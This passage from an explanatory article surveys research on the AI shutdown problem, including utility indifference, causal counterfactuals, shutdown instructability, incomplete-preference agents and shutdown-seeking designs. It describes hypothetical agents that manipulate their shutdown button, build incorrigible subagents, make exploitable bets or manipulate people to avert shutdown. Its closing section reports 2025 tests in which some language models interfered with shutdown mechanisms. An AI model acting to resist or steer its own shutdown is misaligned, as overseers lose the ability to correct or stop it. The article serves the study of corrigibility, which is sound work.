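The commenter tried a more elaborate plan. The agent builds a helper that plays a lottery at 11 p.m. If the ticket loses, the helper tries to kill the agent, and if it wins, the helper pays the agent the winnings at 1 a.m. The agent then stops looking at the world, so at midnight it can't tell whether the ticket won. Armstrong gave the same answer, and the commenter accepted it. Part of the confusion came from the forum post, which grouped possible worlds by what the AI could observe. Armstrong's 2010 report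 groups worlds by their actual history, and a world with a winning ticket has a different history from one with a losing ticket, whether or not the AI looks.

The same solution works for the coin example. If the agent builds the arm, half the time the coin lands heads and the button stays unpressed, which is worth 10. The other half of the time, the coin lands tails and the arm presses the button. The correction gives this outcome the value of tails with the signal blocked, which is 0. The average is 5, the same as for watching, so the agent gains nothing from building the arm.

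This works only if the agent has no influence over the block. If it could tamper with the wire, it could make sure that someone pressed the button and then rig the wire to block the signal only if the agent won the lottery. It would plan entirely for the blocked case, in which it has always won. If the block is independent of everything that happens before it, this trick fails because a winning ticket is as likely given a press and a block as it is given a press alone. The agent therefore uses the true odds for any event that is settled before the signal reaches the block.

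### A bet on the block itself

The agent still plans as if the shutdown signal will fail, however unlikely that is. Suppose the signal fails once in a billion presses, and an agent with $1 million offers a bet to a businessperson with $10 million. The agent will make sure that someone presses its shutdown button. If the signal gets through, the businessperson receives everything the agent owns, and if it fails, the agent receives everything she owns. She accepts because she is almost certain to win. The agent values the bet at $11 million and refusing at $1 million. At the true odds, its expected wealth after the bet is about one cent.

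Armstrong's reply to the lottery objection already implied this. He noted that the AI gives full weight to a reward promised if the random event spares it, even though the event almost never does, and no weight to a reward promised if the event does not spare it.

The bet also gives the agent a reason to get its button pressed, since it can't win otherwise. Armstrong's theorem that the agent gains nothing from encouraging the switch doesn't apply here, because his proof covers only choices between switches that neither add to u nor take away from it, and the agent expects the bet to add $10 million. His version is still better than the paper's on this point. An agent built to the paper's formula can inflate its prospects alone, with a coin and a mechanical arm, while Armstrong's needs someone to bet with, or some other prize that depends on the block.

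### The paperclip game

The two versions are easy to confuse, as the comments on *Double indifference is better indifference* show. A commenter described an AI that wants paperclips. It builds a subagent and then does nothing for the rest of the game. The subagent receives 1 to 10 units of resources, with each number equally likely, and can turn each unit into a paperclip. It can also press a button that changes the original AI's goal to staples, and it can make 42 staples however many units it receives.

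If the subagent never presses the button, it makes 5.5 paperclips on average. The commenter proposed a subagent that presses the button if it gets 5 units or fewer. The button stays unpressed only when there are between 6 and 10 units, which yields an average of 8 paperclips. After a press, the AI's utility is 42 for its staples, minus the 42 it expected, plus a bonus of 8. Both cases are worth 8, so this subagent seems to do better than one that never presses the button.

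Armstrong replied that he had been sloppy with his definitions. He said the bonus should be what the AI expects from paperclips if someone presses the button *and the change fails*. The subagent presses only when it has between 1 and 5 units, so the bonus is 3. The total is then 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 3 = 5.5, and the advantage disappears. (Armstrong's own calculation pairs the 3 with the unpressed case and the 8 with the pressed one, which gives the same total.) The commenter accepted the correction.

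The formula in "Corrigibility" would give 8, because it does use the unpressed button for comparison. The number of staples makes no difference under either formula.

### What the authors concluded

Soares and colleagues thought that perhaps no simple combination of U_N and U_S in this form could meet all five conditions. They were more hopeful about solving the problem of managing the news. An agent that presses its button after bad luck, as if this prevented the bad luck, reminded them of evidential decision theory, which rates an action by how good the news of having taken it would be. The philosopher David Lewis had criticised that theory in 1981 for recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news". Soares and colleagues suggested that the agent might instead reason about what would happen if the button were not pressed, but they left the details to later work.

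The neglect of subagents seemed harder to fix, because utility indifference works by compensating the agent for whatever it loses in a shutdown. "Corrigibility" also raised the possibility of giving up utility maximisation altogether, but offered no replacement.

Even with a perfect way of combining the two goals, someone would still have to write the shutdown goal, U_S. A program on a single computer that has barely affected the outside world can save itself to disk and turn off the power, but an agent halfway through putting up a building has no obvious way to stop. If it immediately stops controlling its heavy machinery, it may endanger people nearby. If it has to take down everything it has started, parts of it must keep running for hours or days. If it is told to dispose of dangerous materials first, it could follow the wording in a way nobody intended.

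The fourth condition, on obedient subagents, also conflicts with the fifth, on otherwise maximising U_N. Making subagents obedient takes time and effort that a U_N maximiser would spend elsewhere, so the programmers have to decide how much U_N the agent should give up for it. Theorem 6 shows that the correction sets this amount to zero. Telling the agent to preserve its shutdown behaviour however much U_N it loses would be no better, because the agent might then spend resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

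## Whether indifference can be turned into corrigibility

After MIRI released its report in 2014, readers discussed online the suggestion that the agent should consider what would happen if nobody pressed the button. Soares joined the discussion, which produced a formula meant to fix both faults.

### Adding the shutdown utility instead of subtracting it

One commenter proposed changing the bonus after a press to the U_N the agent could still have earned from its actual position, to stop it from managing the news. In the coin example, the agent would then gain nothing from the arm that presses the button after tails.

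That left the neglect of subagents. A second commenter proposed dropping the penalty that subtracts the expected U_S after a press, and adding a U_S term to the unpressed case. Soares rewrote the combined idea with causal counterfactuals. The agent's utility becomes

- U_N + E[U_S | do(pressed)] if the button is unpressed
- U_S + E[U_N | do(unpressed)] if someone has pressed it.

Here do(pressed) means that an outside intervention sets the button to "pressed" without changing anything that happened earlier. Unlike an ordinary press, which is evidence that something alarmed the programmers, a press by intervention gives no evidence about what happened before it.

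Both cases now contain both utilities, so the agent has a reason to prepare for shutdown whether or not it expects the button to be pressed. In the construction example, software that obeys the button is worth 99.9 + 10 = 109.9, and software that ignores it is worth 100 − 1,000 = −900, so the agent writes the software that obeys. The paper's formula had valued them at 99.9 and 100, which favored the software that ignores the button. The agent also now has a reason to keep its own shutdown code and build subagents that shut down too.

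Obedient software improves the shutdown case by 1,010, so the agent writes it only if the loss of U_N is smaller than that. The second commenter imagined an AI that decides it must take over the world to save it, and leaves its army of subagents incorrigible because so much U_N is at stake. Multiplying U_S by a large number would prevent this, but U_S would then outweigh U_N in everyday decisions. The commenter proposed a U_S that penalizes large failures much more than small ones. Nobody yet knows how to write U_S, and this requirement would make it harder.

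Soares also made a slip in his formula by calculating the counterfactual terms from what the agent knew before its observation. If the agent builds the arm, the button stays unpressed after heads, which is worth 10. After tails the arm presses it, and the bonus is 5, the average over both sides of the coin. Without the U_S term, which is the same throughout, building the arm is worth 7.5 and just watching is worth 5, so the agent still builds the arm.

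The first commenter's version avoids this by taking the coin as it landed. So does the version that Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, call causal indifference and credit to Jessica Taylor. There the agent picks the plan with the highest value of

E[U_N | do(unpressed)] + E[U_S | do(pressed)].

An arm that reacts to the coin changes neither term.

### Blackmail, bad bets and bombs

Another commenter found a way to exploit the repaired agent. Suppose the agent knows that people are about to press the button, and someone offers to take 1 unit of U_N from it now and return 2 if the button is unpressed. The agent accepts, even though it will lose 1 unit, because its utility after a press includes the U_N it would have had with the button set to "unpressed", and in that case the deal is worth −1 + 2 = 1.

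Soares replied that the wording of the deal matters. If the payment depends on whether people physically push the button, the agent refuses, because the intervention changes only the button's recorded state and people still push the button. If the payment depends on the recorded state itself, the agent pays. He agreed that this made the agent open to blackmail. The obvious fix is to have the agent act as if nobody else could observe the recorded state, which he thought would be very difficult and "horribly hacky".

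A forum post of May 2016, which described two broader problems, builds the counterfactual out of a random event, much as Armstrong did. A hidden three-sided die very occasionally triggers a mechanism that holds the button up, and equally rarely triggers one that pushes it down. Otherwise the button works normally. The AI's utility counts U_N only in the worlds where the mechanism holds the button up, and U_S only in the worlds where it pushes the button down. Giving nearly all the weight to U_N produces a variant of Armstrong's method. With more even weights, the AI gathers resources and puts off important decisions until it sees which goal it will have. It has no reason to touch the button, because doing so has no effect in any world its utility counts.

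The first problem is that the AI will make bad bets. In the worlds where it cares about U_N, the button's position has nothing to do with whether people tried to press it. If there is an even chance that they will try, the AI will stake $1 to win $2 on people pushing the button and the button staying up. It wins half the time in the worlds where it cares about U_N, so it values the bet at 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 50 cents. In reality it loses its dollar almost every time. The businessperson exploited the same weakness to take money from Armstrong's agent.

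Yudkowsky pointed out a second, more worrying problem. If people press the button and it doesn't go down, they will try to stop the AI by other means, such as bombs. The AI cares about U_N in exactly those worlds, so it has a reason to prevent the bombing, perhaps by psychologically manipulating people beforehand. The designers could tell everyone not to use bombs if the button fails, but the post calls this brittle and unrealistic, and people seem unlikely to agree to it.

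Both problems arise because the AI ignores nearly all of the real probability, and so acts on strange beliefs about how people's intentions relate to the button. The post suggests looking for a method that avoids the counterfactual, but expresses doubt that one exists. *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, a later post by John Wentworth, keeps the counterfactual and builds the agent from subagents that each assume a different state of the button. The aim is for anything the agent creates, and anything those creations create, to respond to the button without manipulating it. Wentworth's post presents this as a way past the obstacles MIRI met, but says it does not yet aim to solve the whole shutdown problem.

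### The dispute of 2025

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the subject in 2025 with their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's online supplement includes *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, a conversation with a computer scientist who keeps proposing fixes. The scientist suggests swapping the AI's goals when someone presses the button, then combining the goals into one function, then scaling them so that the AI expects the same utility from each. Scaling works only for a moment, as does the fixed reward for shutting down.

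The scientist then offers "some other clever idea", which the supplement doesn't describe. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that it amounts to making the AI believe that nobody can ever press the button, and that the AI will then manage the news by terrifying its user after every setback. A footnote limits this claim to some of the ideas people proposed. MIRI also ran workshops on the problem with mathematicians, including a gold medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad, but nobody found a really good solution. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that the world has put far less effort into the problem than into string theory.

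On 30 September 2025, Raemon reposted the account on LessWrong under the title *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*. One reader thought of a solution within minutes, then learned that it closely resembled Armstrong's method with a known change to stop the agent managing the news. In the reader's example, Bob is walking to Tower Bridge, where he will earn £1 for every minute left before midnight. Alice has a button that changes his destination to St Paul's Cathedral. If she presses it when he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral, his reward goes up by £10 to make up for the extra time.

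Bob has no reason to press the button or to keep Alice from pressing it. Unpredictable traffic doesn't change this, because the payment depends on conditions at the moment of the press. If Bob gets stuck in traffic and arranges a press, he receives only what he could have expected from the bridge while stuck. The supplement's objection about terrifying the user after a setback therefore doesn't apply to him. The reader concluded that this fully solves the narrow problem of switching goals, and wondered why the book treated it as open when Soares had taken part in the original discussions. By August 2026, nobody from MIRI or elsewhere had replied to the comment in the thread.

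The reader is right about the incentive to control the button, but MIRI's supplement also asks for an AI that preserves the code for switching goals and gives the same button to any AI it builds. Arbital's article makes this the first of three conditions in its definition of the switch problem, which it calls open. The other two are that the AI neither prevents nor causes a press. Bob meets those two but fails the first, as the reader's example shows. He won't spend one extra second on a route that passes close to both places, because the payment compensates him if Alice presses the button. An AI with Bob's incentives wouldn't spend a second making its subagents obey either.

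### A formal test of indifference

Carey and Everitt had already made the gap precise. In their model, an AI makes a decision, a human decides whether to ask it to shut down, the AI makes a second decision, and then the AI and its subagents either shut down or don't. Their example is a chatbot that tries to keep people talking. It can influence whether they ask it to stop and can open a new chat window after they do.

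An AI is shutdown instructable if it meets three requirements. It shuts down whenever the human asks. It ensures that the human is vigilant, meaning that the human asks it to shut down whenever continuing would be worse than stopping. It is also cautious, so shutting it down never leaves people worse off than a neutral baseline. Without the third requirement, an AI could make itself so indispensable that even a vigilant human would never turn it off.

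Utility indifference removes the AI's incentive to control the instruction, and Carey and Everitt prove that it can also produce an AI that obeys the requests it receives. Their proof requires that the human stays vigilant and shutdown remains possible, whatever the AI first does to pursue its normal goal. The construction agent violates the shutdown condition by writing software that ignores the button. More generally, an indifferent AI has no reason to maintain equipment that matters only during a shutdown. Carey and Everitt count Holtman's 2020 design and Armstrong's later work with O'Rourke among the indifference methods.

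Causal indifference needs only the weaker assumption that some plan keeps shutdown possible, because the AI then has a reason to choose that plan. But the proof still assumes that the resulting plan keeps the human vigilant, and the method gives the AI no reason to tell people what they need to know. An AI could keep the button working while withholding a fact that would make someone press it.

Carey and Everitt also propose an algorithm in which the AI pursues its goal with their three requirements as constraints. The algorithm works by definition, but checking for vigilance and caution requires the human's true utility function. They admit that anyone who had that function could tell the AI to maximise it instead.

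Nayebi replaces the single utility function with five, ranked so that a lower one can never outweigh a higher one. Deference to humans comes first, then keeping the switch accessible, honesty, low impact and finally the task. He proves that these agents stay corrigible in an off-switch game with many rounds and limited information, and that small errors in learning the five functions cause only a limited risk of failure. Obedience therefore has the priority that it lacks under Theorem 6. Someone still has to specify or train the four safety functions, and the proofs don't show how to make them accurate enough in the real world.

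### Doing without a complete ranking

Some critics think MIRI was wrong to start from expected utility maximisers. One reader of the repost argued that to support the book's confidence, the field would need something like 20 papers in the style of "Corrigibility", each weakening the assumptions in a different way. Defenders of MIRI asked for an example of a highly intelligent agent that isn't an expected utility maximiser and lets people switch its goals safely. They were given Thornley's answer.

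In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems about a wider class of agents than the 2015 paper covers. The first, described earlier, links an agent's preferences about the button to what the agent does about it. The second is that an agent that discriminates finely enough between outcomes to be useful will often have preferences about the button. The third is that an agent that cares enough about the future to be useful will accept losses now to control the button later, and the more patient it is, the more it will give up.

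Thornley uses the theorems as a list of assumptions that designers might break, and he chose to break completeness. Roughly, completeness means that if an agent has no preference between two options, any small improvement to one will make the agent prefer it. Utility indifference accepts this assumption and recalculates the correction to keep the agent exactly indifferent. Thornley wants an agent that can still have no preference after one option is slightly improved.

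In his example, you have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but you prefer mint with chips to plain mint. You can't represent these preferences by giving each flavour a single number. Wentworth reaches a similar conclusion in *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*. The behaviour we want from the agent reveals incomplete preferences, because it would spend resources to improve outcomes both when the button is pressed and when it isn't, but refuse to spend them to influence whether it is pressed.

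In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between possible lives of the same length, where a life ends at shutdown. An agent that wants paperclips would prefer a ten-day life with 50 paperclips to a ten-day life with 40, but would have no preference between either of these and a two-day life with any number of paperclips. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility but ignores how likely each length of life is. If blocking the shutdown button uses up wire that could have made a paperclip, the agent makes fewer paperclips in a life of any given length, so it leaves the button alone.

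Thornley takes having no preference to mean just choosing at random, which people can train an agent to do. The trainers lower an agent's reward for repeatedly choosing lives of the same length and prevent it from remembering its earlier choices. He and his co-authors tested this on simple reinforcement learning agents, and it worked well.

The standard objection is that other people can exploit incomplete preferences. Suppose an agent has mint ice cream with chocolate chips. It has no preference between that and pistachio, or between pistachio and plain mint, so it may swap the first for the second and the second for the third. It now has something it likes less than what it started with, and could then pay to get the chips back. An intelligent agent might foresee this and complete its preferences, which would restore its reason to care about the button. Thornley replies that the agent can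 make a plan and stick to it, for example by refusing any trade that leads to something worse than what it had before. Some philosophers call this irrational because the agent's choice then depends on the past. Thornley thinks that hardly matters to an engineer, who only needs the agent to be able to do it.

This answers the claim that incomplete preferences can't last, though it doesn't show that a trained agent will keep them as it grows more capable. Thornley wants only an agent that doesn't resist shutdown, and sets aside the further demands of Soares and colleagues that it repair safety measures and make the systems it builds corrigible too.

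### Agents that want to be shut down

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down, rather than AIs that are indifferent to shutdown. They argue that developers could train this goal by reinforcement learning, and that it avoids some of the dangerous side goals that come with wanting to survive. It could also work as a tripwire, because an AI that unexpectedly became able to shut itself down would do so and reveal the ability.

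The obvious objection, which is behind Theorem 2, is that a shutdown-seeking AI will do harm to make people turn it off. Goldstein and Robinson argue that designers can overcome this. But the AI is useful only if it has to work for its shutdown, so designers must ensure that doing the job is always an easier way to get shut down than frightening them. That becomes harder as the AI gets better at frightening people.

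### What trained models add

Tests in 2025 found that some language models would interfere with a shutdown mechanism in order to finish a task. Critics in the comments on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* cited follow-up work in which the resistance disappeared when the instructions were clearer. An employee of Palisade Research, which ran such tests, replied that some models still resisted after explicit instructions. It is therefore unclear whether the models were protecting a goal or had misunderstood what people wanted. In either case, Armstrong's correction couldn't be applied to them directly, because training shapes a model's behaviour by adjusting a vast number of internal values, none of which is a utility function to which a programmer could add a term. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, and compare the shutdown problem to a physics exercise about a perfect sphere rolling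 down a frictionless slope. Developers would have to train the model to behave as if it had the correction, and the model may resist that training. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, points out that a partly learned goal often gives an AI a reason to avoid the updates that would complete its training.
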